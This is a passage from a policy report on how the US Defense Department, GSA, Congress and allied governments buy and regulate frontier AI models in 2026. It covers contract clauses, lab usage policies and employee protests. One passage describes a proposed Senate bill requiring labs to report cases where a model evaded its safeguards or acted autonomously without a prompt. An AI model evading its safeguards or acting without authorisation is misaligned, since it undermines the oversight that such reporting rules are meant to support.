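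DOD partly filled this gap itself. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which required "any lawful use" terms, also banned models with ideological "tuning" and gave CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a question about what objectivity means when a model is assessing an adversary's intentions. Two competent analysts can read the same troop movements differently, so a benchmark built on settled facts would be little help in judging that kind of work.

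OMB wanted agencies to collect a lab's usage policy so that they could understand the product, whereas Hegseth treated such policies as an obstacle. GSA then tried to override them across the government.

### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies, including DOD, can order from. The best known is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers with terms already agreed. A new clause in GSA's contracts can therefore change the terms for many buyers and sellers at once.

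On 6 March 2026, GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

Mondaq's article argued that GSA had turned DOD's demand on Anthropic into a standard term for every AI vendor. The draft clause's wording supports this, and GSA published it a day after DOD ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products. But the clause is dated February 2026, so GSA had probably begun writing it before the dispute peaked. Hegseth's order of 9 January is more likely to have been the model for the clause than the ban on Anthropic.

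The March draft also left vendors more room than its critics suggested. GSA specified that the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. A lab would have had to switch off filters that enforced its own policies, but it could probably have kept the refusals it had trained into the model. The draft also let an agency and a vendor agree to change the licence for a particular order. A lab might have kept its limits this way if an agency badly wanted its model, but a small reseller would have had little chance of doing so.

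GSA dropped the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals from its second draft, published on 17 June. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the new licence was "strictly limited" to the work defined in the contract or order, and it covered only the model's commercially available features unless the parties specified otherwise. An agency that bought a standard commercial model would therefore also have got the model's usual refusals.

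GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause very probably omits a lawful-purpose licence and a ban on refusals. Both were among the most disputed terms, yet neither appears in two detailed accounts of the clause, FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
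|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The work in the contract or order | A licence to use the model, with no report of "any lawful purpose" returning |
| Vendor refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's own policies | No such ban | No report of the ban returning |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | A duty to ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
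| Foreign AI | A complete ban | A duty to maximise use of US-controlled models | A duty to maximise use of US-controlled models |
| Contracts affected | Any in which the contractor supplies or uses AI | Those in which a language model processes government data | Those in which the government buys a language model, or a product with one as a material feature, and its data goes directly into the model or comes out of it |

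The final clause still overrides a vendor's commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). If an agency's order includes a task that the lab's usage policy forbids, the agency could argue that the order prevails. A lab that wants its limits to apply should therefore check what each order covers rather than rely on its standard terms.

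GSA made the neutrality terms stricter in its June draft and then much looser in the final clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, pointed out that the June draft had removed the qualifier "commercial efforts", so a contractor could no longer excuse a biased answer by pointing to its AI supplier's normal practices. The final clause replaced the list of principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change in FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. She considered the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

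The shorter version still allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and requires vendors to supply documents on the unbiased AI principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use such vague wording to reject a vendor over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, saw the same risk but thought the shorter version left less room for political misuse.

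GSA could not cancel the executive order or M-26-04, so an agency that orders a model through GSA may have to add its own neutrality terms. DOD published stricter templates within weeks of GSA's retreat. A lab that sells to DOD both directly and through GSA could face two standards for the same model.

### How far a clause travels

Flow-down matters for AI because many agencies get models through resellers and integrators. GSA's March draft made the main contractor responsible for every company that "directly or indirectly" provided the AI. In Mondaq's example, a 200-person firm sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its model from a lab under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. The firm would have been responsible for the lab's compliance with every part of the clause.

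In June, GSA divided suppliers into four roles, including developer and operator, each with its own clause. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this approach. Under the final clause, contractors pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the AI.

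This approach works well when a lab hosts its own model, because the lab then handles the data and takes on the duties. It works less well when the model runs on someone else's computers. In an arrangement like Palantir's with Claude, where the lab could not see what users typed, most of the duties would probably fall on the integrator and the cloud company, not the lab.

The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, had complained that the June flow-down rules were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (PSC 2026). Such a developer may not know that a contractor has used its model for the government. GSA gave only partial relief. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control rules on to the maker of a "fully open" model, one whose maker has published its code and training data as well as its weights. Many open-weight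 developers do not qualify because they do not publish their training data.

A clause is more likely to change the product that everybody uses if it regulates how a model is trained rather than how it is configured. Under GSA's final wording, vendors are to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for factual accuracy. Because training a large model is expensive, a lab may make the change for all its customers at once. Configuration costs much less, so a lab can give government users their own standing instructions and filters. Labs already make separate versions such as Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil, which makes military terms less likely to spread to the public. There is little evidence so far that M-26-04 or GSA's clause has changed a public model.

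### Limited comment, uneven terms and quick reversals

Federal agencies normally publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before making it final. OMB can issue a memo like M-26-04 without doing so, and Hegseth's lawful-use order was an internal memo. GSA released its March draft through its process for updating Schedule contracts, not as a formal rule, and allowed two weeks for comments, according to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA later extended the comment period by two weeks.

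The second round of public comment was much better. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) gave the public almost seven weeks to respond and received more than 75 comments. But GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its existing regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. GSA (2026) had said in a January memo that a deviation stays in force until the agency withdraws it or adds it to the regulations, with a full comment period to follow. GSA has not given dates for that process.

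McSherry thought GSA should have completed the formal process first. Tillipman defended the shortcut because the government had "gone too long without adequate AI protections" and industry had been able to respond. The drafts support her second point, since GSA changed most of the terms that companies and civil liberties groups had attacked. The lack of public comment is a stronger objection to DOD's lawful-use demand, which affects weapons and surveillance and never went through a similar process.

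Contract terms are also negotiable. DOD's offices can adapt the new templates, and OpenAI and Google each obtained their own wording on surveillance and weapons. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a legal commentary on Hegseth's strategy, argues that DOD has turned oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception", because a new board can waive testing and other checks. It adds that "any lawful use" terms make the government responsible for managing the risks. That would be reasonable if DOD had strong internal checks, but the strategy also weakens those checks. When contracts are secret as well, outsiders cannot tell which rules apply to which model.

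Other transaction agreements (OTAs) create another gap, because DOD wrote its templates for solicitations and contracts, while CDAO's 2025 agreements with the labs are OTAs. A lawyer could argue that M-26-04 still applies, since it covers any language model "procured by an agency", but another could reply that an OTA is not a procurement contract. In a standard contract, an extension like OpenAI's should lead to new terms. DOD could still negotiate the requirements for documents and complaints into its OTAs, as it did with its lawful-use demand.

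A new administration can quickly reverse such rules. OMB's two AI memos of April 2025 replaced those of the Biden administration (Department of Energy, 2026), whose main memo on agencies' use of AI, issued in March 2024, lasted about a year. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. But contract terms can outlast the memo behind them, because they normally stay in force until the contract ends or the parties amend it. A lab could still be following one administration's definition of neutrality on an existing contract while bidding for new work under another's.

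### The case for regulating through purchases

Defenders of this approach point out that an agency can act long before Congress does. GSA went from a first draft to a finished clause in less than seven months. The clause includes reasonable protections, similar to what a careful private customer would want: vendors may not train models on government data without permission, they must report security incidents within 72 hours, and the government can suspend a model at any time.

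The other defence is that a purchasing term binds only companies that choose to sell to the government. By contrast, a statute requiring neutral chatbots would apply to every developer and would probably face a serious First Amendment challenge.

Declining can be expensive, though. Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) explains that a Schedule supplier has 60 days to accept a change that GSA sends to all suppliers, and that refusing puts its whole Schedule contract at risk. That contract may include products unrelated to AI. If a lab's model reaches agencies through resellers, they may also press the lab to accept terms it never negotiated. DOD's exclusion of Anthropic made the possible consequences of refusing more serious.

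The argument from choice is most convincing for terms that protect the buyer, such as secure storage of its data. It is much less convincing when the terms affect people who are not parties to the contract. DOD and a lab can freely agree to terms on analysing Americans' location records, but the people in those records have no say.

### What Congress has done so far

Congress has mostly asked questions. In their letter of 25 March 2026 about "any lawful use" terms, the six senators, all Democrats, gave OpenAI, xAI and AWS nine days to answer nine questions. Senator Warner's office published the text. The senators asked whether anyone had trained or tested the companies' models for lethal warfare without human oversight or for bulk surveillance of Americans. They also asked whether the contracts required that a person be able to step in when an autonomous system uses force (a "human on the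 loop"). The letter put pressure on the companies but could not compel them to answer.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, one of the six, has since sponsored a bill with Jim Banks, a Republican. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which would give DOD 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors. The companies would have to:

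- tell DOD who has access to their model weights and how they protect them
- disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took autonomous actions without a prompt
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- report serious flaws or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete

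The bill would use DOD's buying power before Congress passes any broader AI law. It would give the department better warning of theft, sabotage and misbehaving models, but its reporting rules would not restrict how DOD uses the models.

The reporting rules would apply to companies with DOD deals for AI "worth $100 million or more", along with other conditions. It is unclear from that description whether a deal's worth means its ceiling or the money DOD has committed. All four 2025 awards would pass the value test if ceilings count, since each has a ceiling of $200 million. None would pass if only committed money counts, because DOD had recorded only about $2 million for each lab. In that case, Palantir might have to report while the labs that make the models would not.

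The sponsors presumably mean ceilings, since a bill about frontier AI would make little sense if it left out the main labs. They could make this clear by writing "maximum potential value" into the test. But DOD could easily avoid a test based on ceilings by signing two $90 million agreements instead of one for $180 million. Adding up all of a company's AI agreements with DOD would prevent that.

Congress has come closer to acting on surveillance. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. Such a law would narrow the gap that Anthropic tried to cover in its contract. The main rules on autonomous weapons are still in DOD's own directive.

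The defence policy act for fiscal 2027 could change how DOD uses standard clauses. Field describes a House provision that would limit which defence contract clauses apply to commercial products. If the provision covered frontier models, DOD could find it harder to impose future AI clauses, including protective ones. Both chambers would also make "government purpose rights" the default in their right-to-repair provisions, which are meant to help the military maintain what it buys. The Senate version does not specify how those rights would apply to commercial suppliers or subcontractors. GSA faced the same problem and needed three versions of its clause to work it out. The act had not passed by mid-November, so negotiators could still change or drop any of these provisions.

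## How military work changes AI companies, and how they influence the buyer

Military work can also change AI labs' own rules. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed their limits on military use. CDAO did not sign its agreements with the labs until mid-2025.

### How the usage policies changed

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare" as well as for weapons development. It then deleted the phrase in a general rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy still forbade users to harm people or "develop or use weapons". Heidy Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told the site that OpenAI had moved its emphasis from safety to legality. But the policy was still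 much stricter than "any lawful use", because it forbade weapons development, which is legal for a military.

Anthropic kept its general rules and made exceptions for governments. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, banned designing weapons and tracking people without their consent, including through "battlefield management applications". Emil Michael used the same phrase on CNBC in November 2026, so he was probably describing this commercial policy or a later version of it. The policy also let Anthropic agree different limits with a government customer if the company judged the safeguards adequate. Anthropic announced that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting sabotage campaigns, but not for weapons or malicious cyber operations.

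Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, describes the same exception and the same remaining bans. But Anthropic's terms for DOD had permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic may not regard authorised military hacking as "malicious", and the page gives intelligence analysis only as an example of a permitted use. Even so, readers could not have worked out from the public policy what Anthropic allowed its main military customer to do.

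Meta opened its free Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Clegg's announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. Another partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. Mobile World Live noted that Meta's standard terms still prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses.

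Google had the most to retract because it had published a list of four "applications we will not pursue", which included weapons and surveillance. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still online on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February. The new principles, set out in Google's *Responsible AI*, replaced a firm ban with case-by-case judgments that outsiders cannot easily check. Google now weighs each project's benefits against its risks and considers whether the customer wants custom research or technology that is already widely available.

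### Whether contracts caused the changes

| Company | Change | Date | Related military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed the ban on "military and warfare" | 10 January 2024 | A project with DARPA was already under way; the CDAO agreement came 17 months later |
| Anthropic | Allowed exceptions for government customers | June 2024 | Claude reached classified networks at about the same time |
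| Meta | Opened Llama to US defence users | November 2024 | Contractors were already building on Llama |
| Google | Removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance | 4 February 2025 | It had shared a DOD cloud contract since 2022; the CDAO agreement came five months later |

The CDAO agreements came too late to have caused any of these changes, but the hope of military work could have. The clearest case is OpenAI, which changed its policy partly to fit a military project it had already begun. A spokesperson told Army Technology that the company was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity tools and that the old policy had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

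Google's case is less clear. It won its share of DOD's joint cloud contract while its pledge was in force, so the pledge evidently did not stop it from selling computing to the military, though it would have made some uses of Gemini awkward.

The money on offer is by itself a weak explanation for AI companies' military work. DOD initially committed about $2 million to each lab, and Meta was giving its models away. Companies may still have wanted a place in a much larger future market.

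Google and Meta both cited international competition. Google wrote of a "global competition" for AI leadership without naming a rival, while Meta named China. Meta especially needed this argument because its announcement followed news that the Chinese military had used Llama, as Gizmodo pointed out. In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) saw the move as a defence of open models. Meta could now tell critics who said free American models helped China's army that the models also helped the US military.

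Pressure from the Trump administration cannot explain most of the changes, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made theirs before Trump won the November 2024 election. Google's revision came weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the inauguration (Fortune, 2025), but the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

Rivalry between the companies probably mattered more. Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir and Amazon in the same month that Meta opened Llama to military use, and *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* covered the two moves together. Each company that accepted military customers made it easier for the next to do so. By the time Google agreed to classified work in 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms.

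DOD's contracts directly caused the concessions of 2026, because Hegseth had made "any lawful use" a condition of sale. Google seems to have conceded the most. Its agreement addresses mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only with the words "should not be used for", which legal experts consider unenforceable (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful government use. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so the comparison with Google's might change.

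### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its work in national security and law enforcement, including its existing agreement with DOD. David Kris, a national security expert, helped run the process, and the company held listening sessions for staff, according to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, or high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) made without "appropriate human judgment". But its principles do not rule out intelligence work or offensive military operations. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process.

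The principles require people to make an informed decision beforehand about the type of target, the area and the length of time, but not to approve every action a system takes. For example, a naval commander might authorise an armed drone boat to attack missile launchers on one stretch of coast for six hours. An OpenAI model could apparently choose the individual launchers if the commander understood how the system worked and OpenAI's review had approved it.

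In February, OpenAI said it would not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons. It says this restriction is consistent with the principles, but read literally, the restriction would rule out the drone boat. The principles are closer to DOD's directive, which also relies on "appropriate" human judgment. OpenAI may have adopted DOD's standard to keep DOD as a customer, or because it was the best-developed standard available. Either way, the company's principles now add less to DOD's rules on weapons than its February announcement suggested.

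OpenAI expects its decisions on individual projects to build up into a kind of case law. It plans to share those precedents within the company but does not promise to publish them. Courts publish most of their rulings, so people can see how judges apply a vague standard. Unless OpenAI does the same, outsiders will find it hard to tell what "appropriate" means in practice.

### Why Anthropic could refuse

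Anthropic's refusal of DOD's terms in February 2026 is a counterexample to the idea that military contracts weaken a lab's limits. Its commercial sales were many times larger than its DOD agreement, so it could afford to lose the agreement. But Google and OpenAI also had large civilian businesses and accepted DOD's terms, so civilian revenue alone does not explain the refusal. Anthropic's leaders seem to have cared more about the two remaining limits, or to have thought that customers and staff would punish them for giving way.

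A large civilian business also gives the government more to threaten. When Hegseth tried to stop defence suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic, he was targeting non-military revenue.

Anthropic had also made large concessions to DOD's demands before it refused, although its public policy hardly changed. Its exceptions in 2024 still did not allow any weapons design, but by February 2026 it had offered DOD terms with only two limits.

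### Employee protest in 2018 and 2026

In 2018, Google employees protesting Project Maven wrote to Pichai that the company "should not be in the business of war". In response, Google let the contract lapse and published the pledge it later deleted. The protest had less effect on the military, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

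In late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with DOD, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter urged both companies to keep refusing to let DOD use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder. Dean then joined more than 30 employees of the two companies in a court brief supporting Anthropic.

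On 2 March, after criticism from staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, OpenAI added terms on domestic surveillance to its agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. The apology suggests that the backlash mattered, but nobody can tell how much of the pressure came from staff and how much from customers.

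The best-known resignation came in early March, after the amendment. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left because she thought surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Decoder (2026) later corrected early reports that had exaggerated her role in the company's robotics work.

Google's employees have achieved less. On 27 April, hundreds of them urged Pichai to refuse classified military work (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). More than 580 people signed the appeal, including over 20 directors and vice presidents (The Next Web, *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). They argued that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the military to respect any limits. Anthropic's experience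 supports this argument, since it could not read DOD's prompts either. News of Google's deal broke that week, and the company told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

Some researchers then left. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, resigned in June. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. In October, Andreas Kirsch resigned because he thought Google's oversight of classified work was inadequate. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, also left that month over current military contracts, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and gives staff channels for raising concerns, according to Hindustan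 Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

Other staff are trying to form a union. In May, two British unions asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 DeepMind staff. Google told Fortune (2026) that employees had not voted on recognition. The staff behind the request want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the 2018 pledge, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked a government arbitration committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Recognition would make it easier for staff to organise but would not give them a veto over Google's customers.

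Employees had more leverage in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs have since weakened tech workers and that Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the 2026 deal. Refusing had also become riskier for Google, because DOD had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

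### Lobbying, job moves and reserve commissions

AI companies have plenty of access to military buyers, but it is much harder to show that this access changed a particular decision.

Lobbying totals show how much a company spent trying to influence government, but not whether the spending won a contract or changed a rule. In 2025, Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on lobbying and RTX, another traditional arms maker, spent $10.6 million, according to Toh and Ayoub. Palantir spent $4.4 million, about twice its 2020 total, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about three times its 2020 total. Palantir's lobbying equalled about 0.5 percent of its defence revenue, roughly 30 times Lockheed's share. That overstates its effort on defence, because lobbying totals cover every subject and Palantir has many civilian customers. Toh and Ayoub give no totals for the AI labs, but they report that Greg Brockman,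 a co-founder of OpenAI, belongs to a group of investors and companies that created a political fund in August 2025 to oppose candidates who want to slow AI down.

The best-documented case of influence is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, because both its advice and the resulting decisions are public. Congress set up the advisory body in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law, with support from both parties. However, Congress had asked for the advice, and the number of recommendations does not show how many served the industry rather than the government.

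People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Obadal, formerly a senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025 and oversees how the service buys. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. Those promises address direct favours to Anduril, but he could still prefer the kind of product it sells. Caroline Zier, formerly deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, now leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, as Broadband Breakfast reported. She presumably understands how DOD makes decisions and knows many of the people involved. There is no public evidence that either move changed a purchase.

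In 2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a special Army Reserve unit. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. Their role is to help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology. The Army says the executives have no part in its contracts with companies.

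That rule would stop Sankar from working on a Palantir contract, but advice on strategy can matter more than a role in one purchase. An officer who persuades the Army to put all its battlefield data into one system helps every company that sells such systems, and Palantir is the Army's largest supplier of them. But Sankar's commission is a poor explanation for Palantir's position in the Army, because the Army already had 75 contracts with the company before it combined them into the $10 billion agreement that year.

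Working groups give suppliers a formal role in DOD planning. The 2025 agreements require the labs to comment on DOD's AI strategy, and Elon Musk helps to direct a DOD study of future warfare. Without seeing the advice and earlier drafts of the plans, outsiders again cannot tell whether officials followed the advice.

### The charge of capture

Toh and Ayoub argue that the industry's influence goes beyond lobbying. They say companies present AI as decisive in war and themselves as uniquely able to provide it, which has helped persuade the government to cut corners in buying and testing. The government has cut those corners, but it is less certain that the companies' claims contributed. Officials who fear China's military have their own reasons to hurry, and Hegseth could see that procurement was slow without companies telling him.

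The dispute with Anthropic does not disprove the charge that AI companies have captured DOD, because suppliers can lose an argument over terms and still win a larger one over how much AI the military buys. DOD overrode the labs' usage policies and expelled Anthropic, its leading supplier, for resisting, which a captured department would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic's rivals gained customers from its exclusion.

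The companies' main defence is that the government needs their expertise. OpenAI argues in its principles that democracies cannot govern powerful AI unless they have access to it and understand it. This is a good argument for briefings and early warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its offer of expertise to the bodies that oversee national security agencies, promising in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) to help them develop expertise and tools.

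Overseers could use that help, but OpenAI would be teaching them how to examine its own products. They would also need their own specialists who can test a model and contradict its maker. DOD is short of such people partly because it halved its independent testing office in 2025, shortly before it signed with the labs.

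## How other countries and NATO buy frontier AI

The Pentagon can choose among several frontier labs, all of them American. Most other armed forces have no frontier lab at home. They can buy from a foreign company, support a smaller domestic one, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Britain, France, NATO and China have combined these options in different ways. Much less is public about their terms than about the Pentagon's:

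| Buyer and supplier | Legal instrument | Security approval | Published sum | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOD and four US labs | OTAs | Clearances and impact levels | Ceiling of $200 million each | The law, plus terms that differ by lab |
| Britain and Palantir | Contract without competition under the Procurement Act 2023 | Accreditation at each security level | £240.6 million over three years | Defence ministry policy; contract limits unknown |
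| France and Mistral | Three-year framework agreement | Unknown, but the models run on French infrastructure | None | Unknown |
| NATO and OpenAI | Unknown | OpenAI vets users; NATO's own approval unknown | None | OpenAI allows only authorised security work |
| China's military and mostly private firms | Public tenders | Suppliers must qualify for classified projects | Mostly small budgets | Unknown |

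### Britain's reliance on Palantir

The best-documented British purchase is from Palantir, an integrator rather than an AI lab. On 30 December 2025 the Ministry of Defence (MoD) signed a three-year agreement for the company's data-analysis software, which supports decisions from strategy to live operations. The MoD awarded the agreement without a competition, which the Procurement Act allows in certain cases. The MoD's *Transparency Notice* (2025) cites two of them: only one company can supply the product for technical reasons, and replacing an existing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. A new supplier would have to rebuild the data architecture and have it accredited again at the required security levels, and the MoD would have to retrain its staff.

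Unlike an OTA, the Ministry of Defence's agreement with Palantir falls under ordinary procurement law, so the MoD had to publish its reasons before signing, which it did 13 days beforehand. Anyone can request a redacted copy of the contract 90 days after the award, according to the ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). In the United States, The Intercept had to sue to see the labs' agreements.

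But the MoD's reasons mostly result from its own earlier purchases. The previous agreement was worth £75 million over three years from December 2022, or £25 million a year, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). The new one is worth about £80 million a year. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that no ministers or former officials with prior links to Palantir had taken part in the process, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*. His answer addresses favouritism, but even an honest official would find it hard to leave a supplier whose software connects the ministry's data.

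DOD replaced Claude inside Maven within months because Palantir's software stayed in place. The MoD would find it much harder to replace Palantir itself. In December 2026 the government awarded the British company Arondite £3.1 million for software that will let the MoD switch between suppliers' models without replacing the underlying systems, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. That should reduce the MoD's dependence on any one lab, but it would do less to reduce its dependence on Palantir. The contract is worth about 1 percent as much as the Palantir agreement.

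Unlike the American ceilings, which overstate spending, British figures can understate it. In the ten years to March 2026, the MoD paid Palantir $375 million but published contracts with the company worth $128 million, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in Fakti's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts*. Part of the gap comes from at least one contract that the MoD kept secret for national security reasons. More than 80 percent of the payments were for contracts awarded without competition.

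The security approvals are similar to the American ones. A company that keeps material classified Secret or above on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X status. Its staff need vetting, and the computer system needs separate accreditation. These approvals also protect established suppliers, since the MoD counted the cost of accrediting a replacement as a reason not to hold a competition.

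The MoD does buy competitively elsewhere. In January 2026 it named 26 companies for a four-year framework under Asgard, a programme to help land forces find and strike targets faster, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The companies include Anduril, Helsing, Oracle and BT. The MoD has said that Asgard has more than £1 billion in funding, but each company's share is unclear.

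The main public limit on how the MoD uses AI is its own policy. The MoD says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry itself decides how much involvement is appropriate, as the Pentagon does under the American directive.

The MoD's internal checks on everyday AI use look weak. After a Freedom of Information request, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. The UK government has also created a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to its *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Hegseth's strategy includes a similar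 power to waive requirements, and such exemptions speed up buying without making the product more reliable.

### France's agreement with Mistral

France's armed forces ministry gave Mistral, a French AI lab based in Paris, a three-year framework agreement in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value. Even a published total would not show how much France had spent, because a framework agreement sets the terms on which a buyer can place later orders.

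France's armed services can use Mistral's models, software and services, as can public bodies attached to the armed forces ministry, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement, and the models run on France's own infrastructure (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*).

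The French Ministry of the Armed Forces says AMIAD had already signed a protocol for closer ties with Mistral. By April 2026 their joint research included robotics and embedded systems (software that runs inside a device), according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). There is little public evidence of how soldiers use the models. Army Recognition suggests they might use them to translate manuals and search maintenance records, but it infers this from Mistral's products.

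France chose Mistral mainly for control. A French model running on French machines keeps military data away from American companies, which US courts and agencies can order to hand over data. France put €130 million into defence AI in its 2024 budget and has built a classified supercomputer called Asgard, which is unrelated to the British programme of the same name.

The drawback of this independence is that the ministry has to accept a weaker model or buy abroad if Mistral falls behind the American labs. A slightly weaker model may be good enough for summarising maintenance reports, but the difference would matter much more in cyber defence, where an attacker may be using the best model available. France seems to recognise this, because its national cyber agency already has access to OpenAI's security models.

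The public accounts of the ministry's agreement with Mistral do not describe any limits on military use, and outsiders cannot check what the two agreed. The French government has more influence over Mistral than it could have over OpenAI, but that influence also makes Mistral less likely to refuse a request from the ministry.

### NATO's use of Maven and OpenAI

NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys technology for the alliance's shared institutions, while member states equip their own forces. NATO announced in April 2025 that the agency had bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The process took six months from requirements to purchase, and NATO did not publish a price.

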